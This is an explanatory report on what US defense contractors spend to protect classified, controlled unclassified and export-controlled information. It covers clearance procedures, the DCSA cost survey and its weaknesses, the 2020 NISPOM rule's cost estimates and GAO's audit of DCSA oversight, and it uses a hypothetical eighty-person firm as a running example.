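# Security costs of defense contractors handling classified and controlled programs

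## The information contractors must protect and the rules that apply

Private companies design and build most of the equipment that the US armed forces use, and much of that work depends on information the government wants to keep from foreign states. Companies that do this work must spend money to comply with rules about whom they may tell, where they may keep documents and which computers may process the data. Congress and successive presidents created three bodies of these rules at different times and for different purposes. They cover classified information, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and export-controlled technology.

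### Classified information

Information becomes classified when a government official decides that its release would damage national security and marks it accordingly. The decision normally rests on Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classification, though data on nuclear weapons falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The three classification levels are based on the harm that could reasonably follow from a leak. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, lists these harms in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) as damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

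Some classified information carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns or derives from intelligence sources and methods, and agencies must keep it within formal access systems that the Director of National Intelligence sets up. A special access program places similar restrictions on an especially sensitive project. Two Top Secret documents can therefore require different rooms and different access lists.

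Contractors cannot make original classification decisions. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rules for companies in the Code of Federal Regulations, only officials whom the President, the Vice President or an agency head has designated in writing may do so. A contractor's employees classify derivatively, which means that when they write something new from classified material, they carry over the source document's level or look the item up in a security classification guide. On a defense contract, the government identifies the right guides in a form, the DD 254, that it attaches to the contract.

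ISOO examined nine of the guides in fiscal year 2024, from the Commerce and State Departments and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found eight deficient in at least one required element. Two did not give the level for each item of information. Nine guides are too few to estimate how common these deficiencies are across the government. A contractor with a vague guide must either over-protect information or stop and ask, and both use up paid time.

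### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. It commonly includes engineering drawings of military equipment. President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 in November 2010 to replace the agencies' differing practices with one system, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) runs under 32 CFR Part 2002. Adoption has been slow. ISOO reported that about half of federal agencies had completed and implemented a CUI policy by the end of fiscal year 2024, almost fourteen years after the order.

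What counts as CUI affects a contractor's costs. CUI includes information a company creates or holds on the government's behalf, but not information in the company's own systems that neither came from an executive agency nor was made for one. A firm's private research notes are not CUI if no agency asked for them, even if they would be useful to a foreign competitor.

The CUI rules bind agencies directly and companies mostly through contracts, as ISOO (2026) restated in a September notice to agencies. For years the government had no common contract language for CUI. The Defense Department wrote its own clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, and added the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking that contractors comply, while civilian agencies improvised, according to the law firm Ward & Berry in *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*. Contractors often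 struggle to tell which of their information is CUI, according to *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*, on Mondaq. To address this, ISOO's notice requires agencies to tell the prime contractor which government-furnished information is CUI and how to identify CUI that the contractor develops.

The contract rules were also changing in 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a June proposal to put CUI duties into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the purchasing rules for the whole government. In July the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was to introduce outside certification, according to McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026). Contractors must still protect CUI during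 the suspension because the contract clause requires it.

### Export-controlled technology

Export controls apply to a technology regardless of who paid to develop it. A company that develops a night-vision detector with its own money and never sells one to the government can be subject to them. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, largely for goods with both civilian and military uses.

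Export controls cover technical data as well as hardware. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, technical data includes the blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions needed to design, build, repair or modify a defense article. Giving such data to a foreign person counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Export law calls this a deemed export.

Access to export-controlled data depends on nationality and immigration status. Export law counts permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees as US persons, so they may see controlled data without a license. Only citizens can hold personnel clearances. A non-citizen can at most receive a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and covers only the information the person's regular duties require.

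### One company under three rulebooks

Larkfield Sensors, a hypothetical company of eighty people, makes an infrared camera for military aircraft. One of the camera's modes picks out a particular kind of target, and the Air Force has classified that mode's performance Secret. The drawings of the camera's housing, which Larkfield produced under its Air Force contract, are controlled unclassified information (CUI). The camera is on the Munitions List and its cooling unit is on the Commerce Control List, so Larkfield would have to follow export law for both even without an Air Force contract.

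At Larkfield, a citizen without a clearance can use the housing drawings but cannot see the performance data for the classified mode. The same applies to a permanent resident, unless the contract sets a tighter limit on the drawings. A German engineer on a work visa needs export authorization to open the drawings, although nothing in them is classified.

CUI excludes classified information by definition, but one document can contain both, and ISOO keeps guidance in force for such documents. Export-controlled information can also be classified or CUI. Larkfield's test results for the classified mode are both export-controlled and Secret, because technical data includes classified information about items on the Munitions List. Its housing drawings are both export-controlled and CUI. Larkfield needs an office network that meets the CUI standard, a separate computer for the classified mode, and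 a nationality check that applies to both. Compliance with one set of rules does not prove compliance with another, though Larkfield can share some of the expense, such as a badge reader on the front door, across all of them.

### The National Industrial Security Program

For classified information, at least, companies now deal with one security program instead of many. The Department of Defense estimated in *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) that 21 agencies had been placing their own industrial security requirements on contractors. Two agencies could demand different protection for information at the same level, so even the type of safe required for an item might change from one contract to the next. A company with several government customers had to meet several standards, and the government paid for the duplication through contract prices.

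In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush directed the National Security Council to explore a single industrial security program that would improve protection and save money. Executive Order 12829 created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) on January 6, 1993. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) lists four aims for the program: uniform procedures, reciprocity (one agency accepts another's clearance decisions), an end to duplicate or unnecessary requirements, and lower security costs. The program's operating manual, the NISPOM, became a federal regulation in February 2021.

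The NISPOM does not make security requirements completely uniform. An agency can still write contract security provisions that go beyond it, as the Department of Defense acknowledged when it published the regulation. The Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security keep authority over their own special classes of information. Contractors must also report redundant inspections and duplicate clearance processing to ISOO. This requirement suggests that the drafters expected some duplication, but it does not show how often duplication happens.

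The National Security Council sets overall policy for the program, and ISOO monitors how agencies carry it out. Five cognizant security agencies deal directly with companies. They are the four bodies named earlier and the Defense Department, which has by far the most contractors. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears and inspects companies for the department and 35 other agencies. DCSA reports in *National Industrial Security Program Oversight* that it supervises about 12,500 cleared contractor facilities. The number of firms is smaller, because a headquarters, a subsidiary and a branch office can each count as a facility.

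None of these arrangements covers all of Larkfield's obligations. Larkfield answers to the contracting agency for CUI and to the State and Commerce Departments for exports.

### Four separate approvals

People in the industry say that a company, an engineer, a room or a computer "is cleared", but the term refers to a different government decision in each case.

A facility clearance is a finding that a company, rather than a building, is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. Larkfield cannot apply for one by itself. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on a real need for access. The clearance comes with staffing and reporting duties, but it does not permit the company to store classified material. A company can hold a facility clearance without owning a safe if its employees read classified material only at a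 military base.

A personnel clearance, which belongs to an individual, is also only a finding of eligibility. Before a cleared engineer at Larkfield may open a Secret file, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means someone who lawfully holds the information has decided her task requires it. Her clearance alone does not entitle her to read other Secret files.

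Approval to store classified material depends on where it will be kept. Small items can go in a government-approved security container. Material that is too large or awkward for a container, as Larkfield's test bench would be, needs a closed area, which is a space with its own protections. SCI must be kept in a SCIF, a room that the government has accredited under a stricter intelligence directive.

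A government official must authorize each computer system before it processes classified information, even if the room that houses it is already approved. A company that runs such a system on its premises must also appoint a manager for the system's security. Some of the standards for authorization come from outside the NISP. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* that a June memorandum re-established a committee under the director of the National Security Agency to set baseline requirements for systems that handle classified information.

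Some approvals must wait for others, which affects the schedule. Larkfield's employees may not see classified information through its contract until the company has its facility clearance, even if they are already eligible. The company cannot get a final facility clearance until its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program have personnel clearances. Storage approval also requires a facility clearance. The government can, at its sole discretion, grant an interim facility clearance while investigations continue.

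### One-time, recurring and delay costs

Each approval creates a cost at the start, a cost for as long as the company keeps it, and a cost of waiting.

| Approval | Spending at the start | Spending that recurs | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance (the company) | Paperwork on ownership and management | Security staff, reports, government reviews | All classified work |
| Personnel clearance (one person) | Staff time on the application and first briefing | Refresher training, personal reporting | That person's classified tasks |
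| Storage approval (one place) | Construction, locks, alarms, containers | Alarm monitoring, maintenance, inspections | Any work that needs the material on site |
| Computer authorization (one system) | Separate equipment, security documentation | Updates, monitoring, a system security manager | Use of the system, even in a finished room |

The costs in each row depend on different things. A company pays for its facility clearance largely once, however many contracts it wins, so a large firm can spread the expense more easily than a firm with a single classified contract. Personnel clearance costs rise with the number of people cleared, and construction costs rise with the amount of secure space. An estimate that multiplies one average cost by headcount will miss these differences.

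Delay is the hardest cost to see in a company's books. If a new engineer at Larkfield waits two months for a clearance decision, the company pays two months of salary, may get little work in return, and records the expense as labor. A contract lost because approval came too late does not appear in the accounts. ISOO reported progress on waiting times in fiscal year 2024. The CIA reduced its polygraph backlog, which brought average processing for industrial contractors to about 60 days, and DCSA introduced conditional clearances that let some people start work before a final decision. In the same year, industry and government representatives were still meeting about a backlog in vetting companies.

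A contractor also risks losing the money it spends up front. A cleared defense contractor signs a security agreement with the government that either side can end with 30 days' notice, for instance when the government no longer needs the company to have access. If Larkfield's Air Force contract ends and no other classified work follows, the company can lose its clearance while still paying for the room.

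## How much contractors spend in total, and how it was measured

US contractors spent roughly $1.4 billion protecting classified information in fiscal 2017, the last year for which the government surveyed them. The figure covers only sites where companies store classified material, and it excludes the cost of protecting CUI and complying with export controls. The estimate has several weaknesses, but nobody has published a better one.

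Officials once thought these costs were impossible to count because they were mixed with other overhead, according to ISOO's *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities*. The government first reported classification costs in April 1994, at the initiative of Representative David Skaggs of Colorado (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). By then, the executive order that created the NISP had required agency heads to account for the program's costs every year. In 1995, a working group from government and industry designed a survey of contractors.

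### How the survey worked

DCSA, known as the Defense Security Service until 2019, started from a list of facilities approved to store classified material and sorted them into five categories by the size, scope and complexity of their security programs. The Department of Defense's *Industry Cost Collection Report Survey*, which describes the survey's methods, lists 21 facilities in the top category, 75, 120 and 297 in the next three, and 3,375 in the lowest. The agency surveyed every facility in the upper four categories and a random third of the lowest. There were so few very large sites that missing one or two could noticeably change the total.

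The two-question survey went to each facility security officer (FSO), who reported the annual cost of security labor in burdened dollars, meaning wages plus benefits and overhead. Security labor meant people whose jobs exist to carry out the government's rules for classified information, along with any guards the rules required as an extra control. The FSO also estimated what percentage of the facility's total security costs went to labor. Dividing the labor cost by that percentage gave the facility's total security cost.

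Suppose Larkfield spends $90,000 a year on security labor and its FSO thinks labor makes up 75 percent of security spending. Larkfield's total comes to $120,000. If she had guessed 60 percent, the total would have been $150,000. The survey's designers accepted this weakness and didn't measure non-labor costs directly because companies could easily find their labor costs in existing budgets, while the cost of locks, alarms and separate computers was hard to define and compile.

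About 80 percent of the selected facilities took part. Some filled in the form incorrectly, which reduced the usable share to between 66 and 72 percent, depending on the category. The agency filled the gaps with values from similar facilities that had answered. It then removed outliers, calculated an average for each category, multiplied it by the number of facilities in that category, and added up the five results.

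Removing outliers may have lowered the total. DCSA's *Industry Cost Collection Report Survey* (2020), a later statement of the methods, describes removing responses more than 1.96 standard errors from the average. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an average. With 700 responses, it is about one twenty-sixth of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual facilities differ, so the rule as written would discard most ordinary responses. "Standard errors" may be a mistake for "standard deviations." Even with standard deviations, the rule would mostly remove high values and lower the estimate, because a few facilities spend far more than the rest.

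### The 2017 estimate

The Defense Department gave the results for fiscal 2017 in the 2020 notice that added the NISPOM to the Code of Federal Regulations. Of 3,658 facilities with approved storage, 1,038 responded. The department estimated a total of $1.413 billion, with a margin of error of $73 million and a 95 percent upper limit of $1.486 billion. ISOO's practice was to use the upper limit, so its *2017 Report to the President* gave industry's cost as $1.49 billion.

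The margin of error is probably too narrow because it reflects sampling error but not mistakes in the FSOs' percentages. The department also assumed that facilities that did not respond had costs like those that did. Borrowed values narrow the margin further if the calculation treats them as real answers.

The averages differ greatly by size:

| Facilities with approved storage | Average security cost, fiscal 2017 |
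|---|---|
| Small businesses | $133,612 |
| Other businesses, excluding the largest facilities | $432,312 |
| Other businesses, including the largest facilities | $864,662 |
| The largest facilities alone | About $4.8 million |

Dividing $1.413 billion by 3,658 gives an overall average of about $386,000. That is nearly three times the small-business average and about 8 percent of the average for the largest facilities. An eighty-person company like Larkfield that budgeted from this average would badly overestimate its costs, and a major aircraft plant would underestimate its own by even more.

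If the averages in the table all describe the same facilities, the largest sites were about a tenth of those outside small business and accounted for more than half of that group's spending. The Defense Department put the small-business share at $316 million, or 21 percent of the upper-limit total. At $133,612 per facility, that implies nearly two-thirds of all facilities with storage were small businesses.

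Most of the spending gap between small and large companies may come from the number of cleared people they employ. In a separate sample of about 1,000 cleared facilities, the department counted an average of 28 cleared employees at small businesses and 179 at others. Dividing the survey averages by these headcounts gives about $4,800 per cleared employee in both groups. The figure is rough because about two-thirds of the facilities in the headcount sample had no approved storage. If facilities with storage employ more cleared people, as seems likely, the true cost per person is lower.

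### Costs outside the survey

The largest known omission from the 2017 estimate is cleared facilities that do not store classified material. The department estimated that there were 12,400 cleared facilities in all, which implies about 8,700 of this kind. They still need an FSO, training and reports to the government, but the department never collected their costs. Including them would raise the estimate by about $117 million, or 8 percent, if each spent a tenth of the small-business average, and by $1.17 billion if each spent the full average. The actual increase is probably closer to the lower figure, since these facilities do not pay for classified storage or for computers to process classified information on site.

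The survey also excluded what the government pays to process facility clearances and investigate contractor employees. It appears to omit sites overseen by the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it covered contractors supervised by the Defense Department.

Time lost by employees who do not work in security is harder to estimate. The survey's definition of security labor excludes, for example, an hour that an engineer spends in a security briefing. The 2020 notice, which introduced a requirement for Secret-cleared contractor employees to report personal foreign travel, gives some idea of how these hours add up. The department expected 543,462 people to take about 484,000 trips a year and to spend half an hour per trip on the report and any briefing. It valued that time at $16.8 million a year.

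Waiting can cost much more per company. Some contractors with British, Canadian or Australian owners used to wait at least 60 days for an extra approval before starting Top Secret and certain other sensitive work. The department estimated that ending this wait would save twenty companies $11.8 million a year, or about $590,000 per company. It assumed that the FSO and either eight or nineteen cleared employees, depending on the company's size, each lost 320 hours a year. The department did not observe those hours, and some of the employees may have had other work. Still, the estimate per company is higher than the average annual security cost of a facility in the table's second row.

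In one respect, the survey total overstates the cost of classification, because a company with valuable designs would pay for some guards, alarms and computer security even if none of its work were classified. ISOO warned in its 2005 report that many of the reported expenses would continue without classification because they also met other security needs. The total is therefore not the amount that contractors would save if classification ended.

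### Why the total does not give a percentage of contract spending

The survey's upper limit equals about 0.45 percent of the $331 billion the Defense Department spent on contracts in 2017. That percentage is low partly because the $331 billion includes contracts that involve no classified information, such as those for food and fuel. The calculation should instead use what the surveyed facilities earned from classified contracts, but the department said it had no figure for this.

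Security's share of classified contract value depends heavily on what those contracts were worth, and that figure is missing. If classified contracts at these facilities had been worth $100 billion, security would have cost about 1.5 percent of their value. At $33 billion, it would have cost 4.5 percent. Both contract values are invented, and the survey provides no basis for preferring one over the other. The facilities also did classified work for other agencies, whose contracts are not part of the $331 billion, so the security costs and the contract total do not cover the same work.

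### The government's own costs

Federal agencies reported spending $18.39 billion on security classification in fiscal 2017, about twelve times the industry figure. ISOO divided this into nine categories. Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems cost $6.59 billion, and security management, oversight and planning cost $5.45 billion. Physical security cost $2.63 billion and personnel security $2.14 billion. Training cost $836 million, and identifying, controlling and tracking classified information cost $388 million. Agencies spent $238 million on operations security and countermeasures against technical surveillance, such as searches for listening devices. Declassification cost $103 million. The last category, for items specific to one agency, came to about $27 million.

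No such breakdown exists for industry, because companies keep their accounts differently from the government. The survey total does not show how much contractors spent on secure rooms, computers or training. Applying the government's proportions to contractors would be a mistake. The government's personnel security spending, for example, includes what it pays to decide whether contractor employees are eligible for access.

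The twelve-to-one ratio does not show who ultimately pays either, because contractors recover part of their security spending through the prices they charge the government.

### The figures since 1995

ISOO's yearly figures for industry and government have moved very differently. The table gives selected years, without adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|
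| 1995 | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1996 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1997 | $0.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1998 | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2001 | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2004 | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 2005 | $1.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 2011 | $1.3 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2012 | $1.2 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2016 | $1.3 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 2017 | $1.5 billion | $18.4 billion |

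The industry estimate fell by 73 percent in 1997 and then doubled the following year. Defense companies were merging at the time, which may have removed some duplicate security offices, but mergers cannot explain the rebound. In 2005 the estimate rose by $696 million, or about 85 percent. ISOO reported that the Defense Department could not explain the increase, because companies had no way to comment on their answers in the survey. In the same report, ISOO said its methods had been stable for eleven years and gave a good indication of the trend in total cost. That is hard to accept for the industry figures, though it may be fair for the government's, which made up most of the total.

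From 2006 to 2012 the industry estimate stayed between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, but it is hard to tell whether spending was really that stable. In its fiscal 2012 report, ISOO described a sample of volunteer companies from four categories of facility, while the Department of Defense described five categories, with random selection in the lowest. Companies that volunteer may have better records or larger security staffs than others. Because the estimate uses the upper limit, a smaller or more uneven set of responses would also raise the published figure even if spending had not changed. The 17 percent increase in 2017 could partly reflect a change in the responses.

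The government totals don't cover the same agencies every year. The fiscal 2006 total excluded the CIA and four other intelligence agencies because their costs were classified, according to the National Archives. In its fiscal 2012 report, ISOO estimated that including the intelligence agencies would add about 20 percent. The fiscal 2016 total did include them, so part of the increase after 2012 comes from counting more agencies. The 2016 costs were a record high among the published totals, as FAS (2017) reported, but those totals overstate how much spending grew.

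Changes in bookkeeping also affected the totals. Reported spending on classified computer systems fell by $1.61 billion in fiscal 2012, mostly because agencies got better at separating out the costs of unclassified systems, which didn't belong in the report.

### The end of the survey

ISOO no longer had confidence in the figures by the time it published the 2017 results. Agencies had told it that they struggled to isolate classification costs where security requirements overlapped. ISOO said it could not audit or reconstruct what agencies had submitted, and that this "undermines the entire cost-estimate reporting process." Its criticism concerned the agencies' figures for their own spending, not the contractor survey specifically. ISOO wanted agencies to list security classification as a separate item in their budget requests, which would have given auditors something to check.

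ISOO then stopped the contractor survey until someone could develop a new method. DCSA still wrote plans for another round in 2020, using the old two-question form. In them, it said the number of facilities was constantly changing, but it repeated the earlier statement's count for every category. The moratorium was still in place that December, and no replacement survey appears to have been published since.

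ISOO still collects some cost data from agencies, but the results are erratic. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the earlier drops came from different accounting methods or from real cuts, and said the fluctuations made it hard to draw reliable conclusions about any one agency or the system as a whole.

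Those numbers come from the fiscal 2024 annual report, which ISOO (2025) published on September 18, 2025. It appears to be the latest one as of early October 2026. Its spending section includes no total for industry, so the 2017 survey is still the most recent measurement of contractors' spending.

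## Obtaining and keeping a facility clearance

The government pays to process a facility clearance and to investigate the company's employees, according to the 2020 notice that added the NISPOM to the Code of Federal Regulations. The company's main expense is the staff time needed to get and keep the clearance. The 2017 survey did not show what security staff did with those hours.

### Sponsorship

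Larkfield's sponsor, whether the Air Force or a cleared company, sends DCSA a request explaining why Larkfield must see classified information. The sponsor can do this as early as the bidding stage, but only if bidders need classified information to prepare their proposals. Otherwise, the agency sponsors only the winner, which starts its clearance after the contract is awarded.

A company qualifies for a facility clearance only if it needs access to classified information. According to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), a contract that requires only background checks or badges to enter a military base does not qualify a company. A cleared company may not advertise its clearance to win business, though it may mention in job postings that a position requires a personnel clearance.

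### From the first email to the grant

When DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. The company has 20 days from that email to submit its legal documents and government forms, and 45 days to submit background questionnaires for its key managers. Their fingerprints are due with the questionnaires or within 14 days afterward. The required legal documents depend on whether the company is a corporation, a partnership or something else.

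The senior management official, the FSO and the insider threat official always need personnel clearances. DCSA then decides who else needs one, considering majority owners and anyone else with authority over the company's management or its classified work. It can require these people to get clearances or let the board exclude them. If Larkfield has an outside director who never deals with the Air Force contract, the board could pass a resolution stating that he will not have classified information and cannot adversely affect the classified work. DCSA makes a similar decision about a parent company.

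The company also discloses its foreign ties on Form SF 328. DCSA checks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions, even if it has never used that power. This could come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing the board. DCSA will not grant the clearance until the company has dealt with any serious foreign influence, usually through an agreement that limits the foreign owner's role.

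In the security agreement, the DD 441, the company promises to follow the NISPOM and accept inspections. The agreement does not commit the government to paying any of the company's costs, so Larkfield would have to negotiate payment for them in its contract with the Air Force.

Before granting even an interim clearance, DCSA holds an orientation meeting with the company and confirms that any foreign influence has been addressed and that the key managers hold at least interim clearances. For the final clearance, every essential manager must have a final personnel clearance at the company's level. A DCSA representative contacts the company again 120 days after the clearance is granted to check whether it has set up its security program.

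### Rejections and waiting times

In March 2023, DCSA was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of companies' initial packages, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog. JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, gave DCSA's averages as 1.93 cycles for a sponsorship package and 2.5 for an initial or upgrade package. If every submission had a 70 percent chance of rejection, the average would be 3.3 cycles. The 2.5 average may be lower because companies do better on later attempts or because some give up. These rates may have changed since 2023.

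*Getting a Facility Clearance*, on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, lists the five most common reasons for rejecting a sponsorship. Two are that the request shows no genuine need for access and that the solicitation doesn't require classified access before award. The other three are paperwork problems, such as a DD 254 that is wrong or contradicts the request. ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* lists common errors in the companies' own packages, including incomplete foreign-ownership disclosures, missing documents on key managers, and organization charts that don't match the rest of the file. ISI is developing software to catch these errors, so it has an interest in emphasizing them.

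There is no official average waiting time for a facility clearance. DCSA says it cannot give a timeline because there are too many variables, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*. ISI, a vendor, estimates that the average is 120 to 180 days or more.

The time needed to clear key managers gives a rough check on that estimate. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, a Secret personnel clearance took 109 days and a Top Secret one took 220, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. If Larkfield's FSO had never held a clearance and submitted her questionnaire on day 45, she would get a Secret clearance around day 154 or a Top Secret one around day 265. A returned package could add weeks, while an interim clearance could let work start sooner. A company whose key managers already hold the right clearances avoids most of this wait.

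### The required officials and their duties

The senior management official is accountable for the facility and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer (FSO) supervises daily security, and the insider threat official runs the program for detecting employees who might misuse their access. One person may hold more than one of these positions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, cleared employees must always fill the FSO and insider threat positions, so a company needs a replacement ready if either person leaves.

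Cleared employees receive an initial security briefing, later refresher training and a debriefing when their access ends. The FSO and other security staff take additional courses. Contractor personnel completed DCSA's industrial security courses 338,136 times in fiscal 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The audit doesn't include the hours spent on them.

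Reporting takes an unpredictable amount of time. If a Larkfield engineer pastes a classified performance figure into an ordinary email, the FSO must immediately start an inquiry. If she finds that classified information may have reached unauthorized people, she sends DCSA an initial report and later a final one that names the person responsible and describes the corrective action and any discipline. The company must have a graduated scale of penalties for such mistakes and keep records that would reveal a pattern of carelessness.

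Companies must also report adverse information about cleared employees, but not rumors. Court decisions since 1967 have given contractors some protection from defamation suits over these reports. Companies must report suspicious approaches to employees to DCSA, and signs of espionage or sabotage to both DCSA and the FBI. They must also tell DCSA about some ordinary business changes, including a new owner, address or key manager. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve such a change and that its computer system accepts only one change at a time from each facility.

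For its insider threat program, the company gathers and combines relevant information, which can come from personnel, security and computer records. At least once a year, it must also inspect its classified work, computer systems, insider threat program and samples of the documents its employees have classified derivatively. The FSO or a colleague writes up the findings and fixes, and the senior management official certifies to DCSA that the company carried out the inspection and corrected the problems.

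A company that stores classified material must also have controls covering who has Top Secret items, why they need them and how long the company keeps them. The 2020 rule lets companies stop numbering each Top Secret file on an authorized computer system if other controls account for it. When a contract ends, the company must return government material, although it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects.

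### The official cost of travel reports

Few of these duties have an official cost estimate. One exception is the foreign-travel report that the 2020 rule requires from employees with Secret clearances. The Defense Department estimated the number of trips using data from the Pentagon's own travel system, which recorded 113,214 personal travel requests and 126,131 travelers in 2019, or about 0.89 trips per person. The department multiplied that rate by 543,462 Secret-cleared contractor employees to get 483,681 trips a year.

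At half an hour each, those trips would take about 241,840 hours. The department valued the time at about $69.50 an hour, which is the pay of a mid-level federal employee doubled to cover benefits and overhead. The total is $16.81 million a year.

The number of trips may be too high because the Pentagon's figures covered only people who had planned a trip, while the department applied the ratio to every Secret-cleared employee, including those who never go abroad. But the half hour covers only the traveler's time. If an FSO spent another 15 minutes on each report at the same hourly rate, the cost would rise by $8.4 million.

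The department then combined the travel reports with the rule's other effects on companies. The largest one-time cost was checking existing contracts to see whether the changes justified a higher price. The main saving came from ending the extra 60-day wait for certain foreign-owned companies. The last row of this table shows the total of the department's figures.

| Effect on companies | First year | Each year from the eighth |
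|---|---|---|
| Travel reports | $16.81 million | $16.81 million |
| Reading the new rule | $9.89 million | $1.98 million |
| Reviewing existing contracts | $54.96 million | None |
| Training employees to report travel | $0.99 million | $0.49 million |
| Ending the wait for certain foreign-owned companies | −$11.81 million | −$11.81 million |
| Net cost | $70.84 million | $7.47 million |

To turn these uneven amounts into one annual figure, the department calculated their present value, which counts a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent today. The present value was $150.26 million, or $10.52 million a year. The annual figure is 7 percent of the present value, which suggests that the department used a 7 percent discount rate and treated the cost as equal annual payments that continue forever.

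The net figure does not show that the savings go to twenty companies and their related facilities, while the other costs fall on cleared facilities in general. Without the savings, the cost would be $19.28 million a year from the eighth year on. Larkfield, which has no foreign owner, would have to file the travel reports but would get none of the savings.

### A ten-person firm and a large site

Some of the FSO's work grows with the number of cleared employees, and some hardly depends on size. The department's assumptions for the 2020 rule allow a comparison of two hypothetical workplaces, a firm with ten cleared employees and a site with 1,000 that handles its company's contracts.

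| FSO's work under the 2020 rule, first year | Ten cleared employees | 1,000 cleared employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Reviewing classified contracts | 9 hours (3 contracts) | 240 hours (30 contracts) |
| Training employees to report travel | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 20 hours | 251 hours |
| Total per cleared employee | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Travel reports to handle | About 9 | About 890 |

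The large site's FSO has over twelve times as much work in total, but the small firm spends eight times as much time per cleared employee. The department's estimate of one hour for training is probably too low for a site with 1,000 people, who are unlikely to all attend one session. Even if training took ten hours, the small firm would spend far more time per person.

Security can be a full-time job for several people at the large site, while at the small firm one engineer might also serve as both FSO and insider threat official. In larger organizations, one person can run the insider threat program for a family of companies, provided each cleared company appoints that person separately.

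In focus groups for GAO, DCSA staff described small firms' difficulties with security duties. One recalled an owner who was also the FSO saying, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer." Another had visited a five-person company where the insider threat program consisted of employees looking at one another. Participants in six of the twelve groups said that many companies were not carrying out insider threat programs effectively, and participants in six linked poor self-inspections to later security findings. These accounts show that the duties can become a formality at small firms, but not how often that happens.

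### Government reviews and GAO's audit

DCSA checks companies through security reviews, which it may conduct without notice. Reviewers can question employees and examine any area or container under the company's control. One DCSA representative can review a small facility with no classified material in a day, while a large facility needs more people and time. If DCSA finds serious problems, it can invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts while it fixes the problems. Existing work may continue if the contracting agency agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information.

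The Defense Department's guidelines call for a review every 12 months at facilities that hold classified material or operate under foreign-ownership agreements, and every 18 months elsewhere. DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. At that rate, it would take about two years and eight months to review each of its roughly 12,500 facilities once.

Those figures come from GAO's audit, which ran from October 2024 to April 2026. GAO examined five years of DCSA's spending, staffing and review data, and interviewed officials and industry representatives. It also held the twelve focus groups, three in each of DCSA's four regions, with 80 employees, or 24 percent of the regional workforce. GAO invited all the managers and a random selection of field staff.

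DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, up from $102.8 million two years earlier. The government therefore spent about $13,000 per cleared facility, on top of what contractors spend. Part of the increase paid for new positions and early work on replacing DCSA's records system. The agency had 479 industrial security staff, 329 of them in the field.

GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point during fiscal 2025. A violation is a failure to follow the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Most were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, and contractors reported most of the violations themselves. By September 2025, companies and DCSA had closed 576 of them, in an average of 67 days. A facility that reports many spills may have a more attentive security officer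 than one that reports none.

DCSA also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities, or exploitable weaknesses in companies' security programs, on record that September. About 71 percent involved procedures, training, reporting, or decisions and records about employees' access, so most of the known weaknesses were in work that depends on staff time rather than in locks or computers. The list is incomplete because DCSA finds most vulnerabilities during reviews and does not review most facilities in a given year.

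The audit does not show how well the duties protect classified information, because GAO was evaluating DCSA's management and did not compare losses at companies with stronger and weaker security programs. The closest evidence comes from DCSA officials, who said they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. This suggests that reviews help keep companies in compliance, but DCSA chooses which facilities to visit first partly by risk, so those that wait longest may differ in other ways. The officials were also seeking more staff, as were participants in all twelve focus groups.

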